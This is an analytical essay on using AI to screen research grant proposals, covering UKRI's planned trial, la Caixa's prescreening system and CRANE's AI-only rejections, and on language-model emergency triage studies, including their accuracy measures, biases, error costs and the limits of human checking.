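In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. One is to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial. UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research is funded and run, will compare an AI system's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The announcement does not specify a model, sample size or measure of success, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

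UKRI has promised to keep human judgement central to funding decisions. Ben Steyn, co-head of the metascience unit, describes the unit's AI work as research and not a commitment to deploy anything, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). Innovation Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), an evidence review written to inform UKRI, was more restrictive, supporting AI for administrative work such as classifying applications but advising against using it for peer review or final funding decisions.

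UKRI will learn very little from the trial if it reports only how often the AI system and the panel made the same decision. Suppose UKRI funds 150 of 1,000 applications, and the standard for comparison is the 150 with the highest average reviewer scores. The table shows the expected results of different ways of choosing 150, using the correlations from the 2023 calls and assuming scores follow a bell curve.

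| Way of choosing 150 applications | Also in the reviewers' top 150 | Same decision overall |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22 or 23 | about 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39 | 78% |
| One further human reviewer | 45 | 79% |

The headline "78% agreement with expert decisions" would be accurate for a system that missed about three-quarters of the reviewers' choices. Another human would miss 70% of them. The trial therefore needs a human comparison, ideally a second panel that judges a sample of the old applications without knowing what happened to them, as NeurIPS did with its duplicate committees. The second panel and the AI system should both see the complete applications but not the original reviews.

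Leakage is also a risk, because UKRI publishes summaries of funded projects but not rejected ones, so a model with web access or recent training data could recognise the winners. UKRI could avoid this by using applications from after the model's training data ends and keeping the model offline, as in the 2023 test. It should also choose the model, instructions and pass mark before looking at the decisions, so that nobody can tune the system to match them.

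Cases where the AI system and the panel disagree will be the most informative. UKRI could give these to new specialists without telling them which verdict was the AI's, and ask which had the better reasons. It could also compare errors across disciplines, institutions and groups of applicants, and have the system reassess some applications with the names changed. These tests would not show how well the system assesses proposals that applicants have written with AI or for an AI reader. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that people partly blame AI writing tools for the rising number of applications, so proposals from a few years ago may be a poor guide to future ones.

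To find out whether the AI system or the reviewers choose better research, UKRI would have to fund some projects regardless of their scores. Some funders already draw lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold. If UKRI did the same and recorded the AI and human scores beforehand, it could later see which scores better predicted the funded projects' results. The findings would take at least five years and would apply only to proposals good enough for the draw. UKRI would also need about 800 funded projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, roughly what Fang and colleagues found for NIH scores.

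## Rejecting grant proposals with AI: la Caixa and CRANE

UKRI's trial will use only applications that people have already decided on, but two other funders have let AI screen live proposals before peer review. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, first tried its system in secret and has two people check every rejection. CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, used AI alone to reject half the proposals to a 2026 call, then promised to redo the review after academics protested.

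### Training on earlier rounds

La Caixa's main biomedical programme offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. It usually receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in twenty. About 200 reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 applicants go on to interviews. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how the foundation tried to use AI to spare reviewers the weakest proposals. They work for the foundation or its contractors, but they are frank about the system's faults.

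Three small language models screen the proposals. They are versions of BioLinkBERT and BioELECTRA, which specialise in biomedical text and are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. The foundation trained them on the full text of past proposals and their peer-review scores, without information about the applicants or their institutions. For the 2023 round, scores below 5.54 formed the bottom class. The system flags a new proposal only if all three models independently put it in that class.

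Two experts who served on earlier selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review.

The foundation also searched its old evaluations for gender or geographic bias and found no evidence of it. That is more than St George's did before automating its selection. However, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to know how large a bias the search could have missed.

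The review scores are a noisy standard. In 2020, finalists moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the reviewers' ranking and the interviewers' ranking. Random shuffling would move them 3.97 places on average, so the reviewers' ranking of finalists barely predicted the interviewers'. The filter's task is easier because it only has to find the worst proposals. Cortes and Lawrence found that conference reviewers were also better at spotting poor papers than good ones.

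### A silent trial in 2022

In 2022 the foundation ran a silent trial, in which the system screened live proposals without affecting the decisions on them. All 546 eligible proposals went to peer review as usual, so the foundation could see what happened to the ones the system would have removed.

The three models agreed in flagging 116 proposals. The checkers overruled the models on 30 of these, none of which reached the interviews. They confirmed the rejection of the other 86, one of which won a grant.

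If the foundation funded 5% of proposals that year, or about 27, then 116 proposals picked at random would have included about six winners on average, and the chance of including one or none would have been only about 1%. The models therefore seem able to recognise proposals with poor prospects.

The human checkers did less well. They rescued 30 proposals that went on to lose and missed the only one that went on to win. A single case proves little, though, and choosing 30 proposals at random would have missed the winner three times out of four. The foundation had also included 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, for comparison, and the checkers turned down a future winner among them. Both winners differed greatly from the projects that usually succeed.

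### What the 2025 figures show

The system went live in 2023. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the figures for 2025.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued by checkers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (silent trial) | 546 | 116 (21%) | 30 (26% of flags) | 86 (on paper only) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 (20%) | 35 (36% of flags) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 (17%) | 46 (38% of flags) | 76 |

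In 2025 the remaining 638 proposals went to peer review and 34 won funding. The screening reduced the reviewers' workload by 11%, but it required two quick readings of each of the 122 flagged proposals. Some checkers from the 2022 trial doubted that such a small saving was worth the effort.

The two checkers overruled 38% of the flags, but this is not the system's error rate. A proposal was rescued if even one checker had a doubt, and none of the 65 rescued in 2022 and 2023 won a grant. Each checker may also have disagreed with the system less than 38% of the time. If the two had doubts independently and equally often, each would have doubted about 21% of the flags, since 1 − 0.79² is about 0.38.

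Nobody knows how many of the 76 rejected proposals would have won, because no reviewer scored them. This is another example of the selective labels problem. If they had been as good as the rest, about four would have won (5.3% of 76). If the system and its checkers made mistakes at the 2022 rate of 1 in 86, about one would have won, but that rate is based on a single mistake, so anything from zero to five is plausible. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation told Nature, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected." The 2022 trial, which found one exception, suggests that their chance is small but not zero.

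Because the budget is fixed, if the AI wrongly rejects a proposal that would have won, the money will usually go to another of nearly the same quality. The error may therefore do little harm to medicine, even though the applicant loses a whole grant.

The foundation could measure its mistakes by sending 15 randomly chosen rejected proposals to peer review each year, mixed in with the others. This would add about 2% to the reviewers' work. So few proposals win grants that a few dozen cases would be too few to estimate how many rejected proposals would have won. But the reviewers would also score each proposal, which would show whether it belonged in the bottom class.

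Such an audit would also protect the training data. The foundation retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to count rejected proposals as examples of the bottom class even though they have no peer-review scores. If the system wrongly rejects an unfamiliar kind of project, next year's models may learn to rate similar projects poorly. The Home Office's visa tool had the same fault when refusals counted as evidence of risk. Experts are supposed to vet la Caixa's training data, but without peer-review scores they have little to check the rejections against.

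### Is a checker who has seen the flag independent?

La Caixa's checkers know that the system has recommended rejection, and at a workshop after the 2022 trial they worried that this would stop them from approaching the proposals neutrally. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues agree that checkers face pressure to follow the algorithm, because doing so spares them from having to justify a different decision. They think this pressure may explain why two experts confirmed the rejection of a project that went on to win funding.

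Experiments on automation bias suggest that the checkers were right to worry. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Harder images could explain some of the drop, but the drop is very large. Grant checkers may be even easier to sway, because a proposal's merit is less definite than a finding on an X-ray.

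The effect depends on what people expect to be held accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. Participants made fewer of these errors if they knew they would be held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

La Caixa tries to encourage its checkers to rescue proposals by reminding them that a mistaken rescue takes up only some reviewers' time, while a mistaken rejection can lose a valuable project. The checkers overrule more than a third of flags, so they are clearly not just approving the system's choices, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they rescue the right proposals.

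Some checkers suggested that the foundation stop telling them which proposals the system had flagged. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues object that checkers would then have to fully review each proposal. This seems only partly right, because the foundation could mix the 122 flagged proposals with 122 others and ask the checkers to reject only those they considered hopeless. That would double the number of quick readings, but it would show whether the checkers could tell the two groups apart without the flag. The 2022 trial was a weak version of this test, with only 13 unflagged proposals among 229.

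### Half of CRANE's proposals

CRANE distributes money from the EPSRC, part of UKRI. In June 2026 it invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months, with about £580,000 to award and up to £50,000 per project. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before anyone saw them. By 5 October, CRANE had promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

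Applicants had received some warning. In its call document, CRANE (2026) wrote that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could reasonably have taken this to mean that AI would help a human reviewer. If a proposal never reaches a reviewer, nobody is accountable for its review, and the panel's ranking covers only what the AI tool has let through. (One of the topics on which CRANE invited research was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control.)

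CRANE did not name the tool or describe any test of it in the call document. Testing would have been harder for CRANE than for la Caixa, which had several years of scored proposals on similar subjects. CRANE probably had few past decisions of its own to test against, because this was the main call of its first phase.

A system also has to be much more accurate to reject half of the proposals than to reject the worst tenth. Scores from Gemma 3 27B, the best model in the test on UKRI's files, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. The table shows what would happen to the reviewers' top 15% of proposals if a funder filtered proposals with a model that accurate, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

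| Filter | Top proposals lost if it rejects 11% | Top proposals lost if it rejects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 34% |

CRANE's tool may have been much better than Gemma. But even a single human reviewer, whose correlation with the average would be about 0.34, would lose 29% of the top proposals by rejecting half of all proposals. Rejecting that many based on one judgement, whether human or AI, will lose many good ones.

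The outcome of the reassessment is still unknown. On 3 December 2026, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and showed no awards. The projects were supposed to start between October and December and finish by June 2027.

### Explaining a rejection and appealing against it

At la Caixa, two named roles are responsible for each rejection, and the foundation can trace whether the models or the checkers made a mistake. It is less able to tell applicants why they failed, because the models have no assessment criteria and instead compare a proposal statistically with earlier ones. The foundation tries to work out which parts of a proposal mattered by running the models on each section alone and on the full text with one section missing.

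Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give an example in which the models rated a proposal more highly when its section on ethical and social issues was left out. This reflects how the models behave, but it isn't a reason that a scientist could answer, and an applicant who took it as advice would delete the ethics section. A useful explanation, such as that the sample is too small, has to come from the checkers, but they evaluate proposals only superficially.

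La Caixa's applicants could not appeal either. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this the major concern and want the foundation to create an appeal process. They admit that ordinary peer review had no appeals, but argue that applicants need them more when human reviewers check the system's decisions only superficially and have an incentive to agree with it. The guide to the foundation's separate 2026 call for healthcare research still rules out appeals against rejection at the eligibility stage, although it describes no AI screening at that stage.

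CRANE's applicants all got a fresh review, which is more than la Caixa offers, but only after a public outcry. CRANE had not mentioned an appeal process in the call document, so applicants to a less newsworthy call might have had no remedy.

An appeal process would also produce evidence of mistaken rejections that the funder's own records could not show. For example, if ten rejected applicants appealed, new reviewers might think four of the proposals deserved peer review. Appeals can't replace an audit, though, because confident applicants are more likely to appeal, so the appealed proposals would not be a random sample of those rejected.

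### What data-protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then a person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues rely on the two checkers to keep la Caixa's system within this rule. They also say that the EU's AI Act does not class grant screening as high-risk.

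A decision can count as automated even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. La Caixa's rescue rate is fairly good evidence that its checkers do more than sign off on the AI's rejections.

British law is now more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may generally make significant decisions solely by automated means, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it.

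CRANE's rejections seem to fit that description, since nobody had read the proposals. The proposals also contained personal data, because applicants had to describe their track records. It is less clear that losing a grant of £50,000 or less is a "similarly significant" effect. It could have been for some applicants, because CRANE allowed early-career researchers to request their own salaries. If the rules did apply, CRANE was probably free to use AI, but it had to give rejected applicants a way to contest the result.

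### Who may delegate a judgement

Funders' own policies are stricter than the law in some respects. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* forbids reviewers and panellists to use generative AI for anything except polishing their language, and bars them from entering any part of an application into it. A human reviewer for UKRI who asked a chatbot which half of the proposals to reject would be breaking this policy. But the policy does not specify whether it binds a network that distributes UKRI's money, and CRANE promised only that its confidentiality and process norms would be "broadly consistent" with the EPSRC's.

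UKRI also signed Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, which seven British research organisations revised in June 2026. They state that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions but may use secure versions to "process" applications. That word covers sorting applications by subject, but it is unclear whether it also covers rejecting them at the first stage, which is as final for the applicant as a rejection by the panel.

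The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, gives its reviewers much less freedom to use AI. Its March 2026 rule, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, bars them from uploading a proposal to an outside service such as ChatGPT, because proposals are confidential. It also bars them, under a principle of non-delegation, from asking AI to understand or evaluate a proposal, even on their own computer.

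The ERC considers understanding the whole proposal a core part of a reviewer's job, and argues that someone who reads an AI summary is no longer judging the work as the applicant described it. It also holds that judging a proposal's merit is a human responsibility. Reviewers therefore may not edit an AI draft into a review or ask AI whether their own review has missed anything important, but they may use AI to search for background information.

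This is an argument about duty, so a better model would not refute it. The rule covers individual reviewers and not funders' own screening, but its reasoning would count against both la Caixa's system and CRANE's, because a checker who starts from an AI recommendation is in much the same position as a reviewer who starts from an AI draft. But if AI reliably detected flaws that people miss, as it seems to do in some journal reviews, the rule would let some of those flaws through by banning reviewers from asking AI what a review has overlooked.

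Funders who want to use AI cite the number of applications. Twelve funders received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports growth ranging from 14% at the British Academy to 142% for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships. Researchers have not established how much of this growth is due to AI writing tools, and Salmon points out that tighter finances also drive people to apply. If the number of willing reviewers stays the same, a funder must either take longer or give each proposal less attention. UKRI wants to speed up its decisions on applicant-led bids to 90 days, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

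The numbers are a good reason to reject some proposals with little effort, but AI is only one way to do that. UKRI is also testing rejection by its own staff, limits on applications from each institution, and distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. These methods also have faults. For example, Salmon notes that institutional limits move the work of selection to universities, which may choose less well or with more bias. A fair test of an AI filter would compare it with these alternatives and with a lottery, with each rejecting the same number of proposals.

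AI-written applications may also make the filters less useful. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that the share of Marie Curie proposals scoring below the 70% quality threshold has fallen from about 20% to about 5%. La Caixa's models learned to recognise weak proposals mostly from examples written without AI. If a chatbot can now give any proposal the vocabulary and structure of a good one, a filter trained on older proposals will miss more weak projects, and a larger share of the proposals it flags may come from people who write unusually.

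## Emergency triage: agreement with clinicians and what happened to the patient

A hospital often finds out within hours whether a nurse was wrong to let a patient wait, whereas a funder seldom learns what a rejected project would have achieved. Researchers can therefore check an AI triage system against what later happened to the patient as well as against the clinician's decision. Tests of language models have mostly used the clinician's decision.

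### How nurses assign a level

More than 70% of American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). The index runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gives a simplified version of the method. A patient whose life is in immediate danger is level 1, and one at high risk or in severe distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will need. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.

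Blood tests, X-rays, CT scans and intravenous fluids each count as one kind of resource, however many tests the patient has. Tablets, splints and simple wound care do not count. Someone with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a CT scan is therefore level 3, and someone with a sore ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4.

The scale relies heavily on the nurse's intuition. The only objective data it uses are vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, according to ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), and the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends little on how much danger the patient is in. Two nurses sometimes give the same patient different levels, a developer of a triage tool says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022).

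### How often the levels prove wrong

Sax and colleagues compared the triage levels nurses assigned with the care patients later received in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals from 2016 to 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses on the team decided what counted as an error.

| Nurse's level | Under-triage if the patient | Over-triage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | used fewer than two kinds of resource and had no critical treatment |
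| 2 | had life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | had critical treatment at any time | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | used two or more kinds of resource, had any listed emergency treatment, or went into hospital | used no resources |
| 5 | used any resource, had any listed emergency treatment, or went into hospital | (not possible) |

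By these definitions, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. Many of these errors were minor, such as assigning level 5 to a patient who turned out to need one blood test. Sax and colleagues counted 1.1% of all visits as meaningful under-triage and 7.0% as meaningful over-triage.

The results for very sick patients are more worrying. Nurses had put only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment in level 1 or 2. They had put 14.1% of those who needed life-saving treatment within an hour in levels 3 to 5. Some of these mistakes look avoidable. When a level 3 patient needed a second-tier emergency drug, it was concentrated sugar solution about half the time, and many of these patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes medicine. A computer could flag such medicines when patients arrive.

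No nurse could have avoided every error, because the definitions use information that did not exist at triage. For example, a patient who looks well at noon and has a stroke at two o'clock counts as under-triaged.

After adjustment for age, vital signs and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients, and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. If 33 in 1,000 White patients are under-triaged, an 18.5% higher risk means about 6 more per 1,000 among Black patients. The true gap could be different, because the standard for correct triage depends on what doctors did. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients with the same symptoms, the nurse will seem to have over-triaged those patients, and some who should have had critical treatment will not be counted as under-triaged.

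### Language models and the clinician's level

*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, November 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category instead of answering in prose. The best got 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases right. On 10,000 real cases from people assessing their own symptoms, the models were compared with an existing triage algorithm, and the best agreed with it only 56.1% of the time. Where the algorithm was wrong, a model that chose the correct category would have been marked wrong.

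The mix of cases can also inflate a model's accuracy. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, published in October 2026, six models got 89% of written cases right, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, which the models recognised well. They more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. A hypothetical model that is right about 98% of emergencies and 80% of other patients would be 89% accurate if half of the cases were emergencies, but 82% accurate if a tenth were.

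*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (August 2026) compared a language model's judgements with patient outcomes as well as clinicians' triage levels. The model read the notes on two children at a time and picked the sicker one. When one child was admitted to hospital and the other went home, the model picked the admitted child 85% of the time, compared with 91% for the clinicians' ESI levels. The model did at least as well as the ESI levels at predicting longer intensive care and death within 30 days. The clinicians' advantage on admission may be partly circular, because the doctors who decided on admission could usually see the triage level. The model also tended to pick the younger child. It was right almost 90% of the time when an infant was sicker than an adolescent, but only about half the time when the adolescent was sicker.

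Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center ran a test similar to Collier's at St George's. They paired real patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models whom to see first. Then they changed one detail in the record. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the models gave some of the high-risk patients lower priority when a stigmatising label was added.

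A model's stated confidence may not show which of its judgements need checking. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their own confidence as "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons with clinicians on real arrivals. Seven models from 2025 assigned ESI levels to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and were scored against the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had chosen at the time. The score was a version of kappa that penalises errors by the square of their size, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.47 and Gemini 2.5 almost the same, while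 GPT-5 scored 0.26 in its "Thinking" mode and 0.18 in its "Instant" mode.

Nedos and colleagues did not measure how well two of the physicians would have agreed with each other, so these scores are hard to interpret. The highest raw agreement they report, 61.7%, is only about as high as a rule that rated every patient as level 3 would have achieved with the nurses in the Californian hospitals, who put 61.4% of patients in that level. The physicians had also seen their patients, while the models had only the notes.

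Clinicians can disagree widely with each other. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the triage levels assigned by nurses and two older models with those assigned by a physician for 1,505 children. The nurses' levels differed from the physician's by an average of 0.49, ChatGPT 4o's by 0.25 and Grok 3's by 0.58. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physician more closely than the nurses did, but the comparison doesn't show that the physician was right.

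The same problem affects a well-known result from 2024. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-4 10,000 pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair was sicker. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) explains that the correct answers came from nurses' ESI levels. The study therefore counted physicians as wrong when they disagreed with the nurse. By this measure, GPT-4 was correct 89% of the time, and on a subset of 500 pairs it scored 88% and physicians 86%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI triage emergency room patients?*

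### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health chatbot for the public, in January 2026. A month later, *Nature Medicine* published the first independent test of its triage advice. The researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, describes the test in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which names the product but not the underlying language model. The researchers wrote 60 cases, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms.

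ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. The 52% figure attracted wide attention, but it comes from only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that these were the only cases of the 60 with "emergency department now" as the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers in total, and 33 of them (52%) were too low. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33, and a physician who later audited the test did not agree that they required an emergency visit.

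Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied whether the case used its original wording or a patient's words, and whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
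|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The same models on the same four cases thus had under-triage rates from 17% to 50%. When they answered a patient's wording freely, every "miss" was advice classified as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Half of these misses came from one asthma case, in which the models told the patient to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, had to convert such advice into one of four letters.

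The comparison shows that 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients, and the true rate could be higher or lower. It does not show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models and their physician checked only 24 answers.

The writer of a test case has already decided which facts matter, and provides exact durations, counts of inhaler doses and, in half of these cases, vital signs and laboratory results. Real patients forget things, describe pain vaguely and worry about the wrong symptom. But a nurse or a chatbot can ask them questions, which the original test did not allow. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, from October 2026, adding a conversation to the record cut GPT-5.2's under-triage by 80%. Those patients and conversations were simulated too, so the benefit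 in a real waiting room could be much smaller.

### A tool trained on outcomes

TriageGO, which began at Johns Hopkins University, learns from earlier patients' outcomes rather than from the triage levels nurses assigned. In 2025, *NEJM AI* published a study of its use at three American emergency departments. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic analysis by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes the tool and its effects.

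The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival. From these it estimates three risks: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two risks is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the risk of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, and may choose another level.

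The departments started using TriageGO at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The study compared the 180 days before each start with the 180 days after, covering about 170,000 visits. The share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Patients in levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area that needs no bed. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

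A before-and-after study cannot fully separate the tool's effect from that of other changes, particularly in a period that included much of the Covid pandemic. The economic analysis has eight authors, four of whom list the medical technology company Danaher or its subsidiary Radiometer as an affiliation. Shorter visits are not evidence of safer triage. The hospital also needs to know whether more patients in levels 4 and 5 later turned out to be critically ill.

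Clinicians' opinions remain part of the standard even when a model is trained on outcomes. Death is an outcome in the plain sense, but admissions to hospital or intensive care are doctors' decisions. If doctors admit one group of patients too readily, TriageGO will learn to predict those extra admissions.

### Pricing the two kinds of error

Two triage systems can make the same number of errors but cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive and 500 of them are emergencies. Systems A and B each make 1,000 errors, so both are 90% accurate. System C makes 500 errors. The hospital decides that missing an emergency is as bad as 20 false alarms.

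| System | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 950 | 90% | 50 × 20 + 950 = 1,950 |
| B | 200 | 800 | 90% | 200 × 20 + 800 = 4,800 |
| C | 200 | 300 | 95% | 200 × 20 + 300 = 4,300 |

System A is by far the best, although C is more accurate. A misses 150 fewer emergencies than C but raises 650 more false alarms, so it is better than C if a missed emergency is more than about 4.3 times (650 / 150) as bad as a false alarm. A and B are equally accurate, but A is better if a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm.

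Hospital staff, and ideally patients, have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency. The data can't be used to calculate this number, and people may reasonably disagree about it. Using a fixed number is also a simplification, because false alarms do more harm when there are more urgent cases than the department can see quickly. System A classifies 1,400 patients as urgent, of whom only 450 are emergencies. If the department can see only 1,000 people quickly, the false alarms will delay some of the real emergencies.

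Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies. They projected that AI triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, depending on the scenario. Even with the most false alarms and the fewest misses prevented, that is 10 extra false alarms for each missed illness prevented, which most people would probably accept. But the projections assume particular thresholds and rates of illness, and the two researchers found that studies often failed to report performance at the thresholds a hospital would use.

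### How treatment hides risk

Because prompt treatment can make an urgent rating look needless, a system that learns from hospital records can get the risks backwards.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients. In the group with severe symptoms, 20 will deteriorate if they wait, but only 4 if a doctor sees them at once. In the group with milder symptoms, 6 will deteriorate if they wait and 2 if seen at once. The nurses sensibly send the severe group straight in and let the milder group wait, so the record shows 4 deteriorations in the severe group and 6 in the milder group.

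A system trained on that record will predict that the patients with severe symptoms are safer. It will also seem more accurate than the nurses, because the record shows what happened under the nurses' choices. If the hospital follows the system's predictions and reverses the order, 20 patients in the first group and 2 in the second will deteriorate, raising the total from 10 to 22.

Counting treatments as well as deaths partly solves this. Under the definitions Sax and colleagues used, a patient whom doctors saved with a ventilator was critically ill, even if the patient went home a week later. TriageGO's outcomes also include intensive care and emergency surgery. But counting treatments creates the opposite problem, because the rating can lead to the treatment. A doctor may order more tests for a patient only because the nurse chose level 2, and those tests will then make level 2 look right.

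This can make real figures hard to interpret. *Emergency Severity Index Stratified by Post-Triage Lactate* covers 3,909 patients who were admitted to hospital and had a blood test for lactate, a sign of serious illness. Of these, 20.3% of level 2 patients and 8.9% of level 3 patients went to intensive care, yet their 30-day death rates were almost the same, at 5.5% and 4.7%. Faster treatment may have saved many of the level 2 patients. Another possibility is that nurses are poor at distinguishing the two levels, and that being assigned level 2 itself made doctors quicker to use intensive care. The sample is also selective because doctors chose whom to test and admit, and low-risk level 3 patients were probably the least likely to be included.

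### Do physicians know something the score does not?

A hospital may still need physicians' judgement even if a formula predicts outcomes better than they do. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using data on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut.

Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can go home. Alur and colleagues treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. The table converts the published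 error rates into numbers per 1,000 patients.

| Who goes into hospital | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes among patients sent home | Needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physicians chose | 55% | 4 | 441 |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 60% | 8 | 389 |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 |

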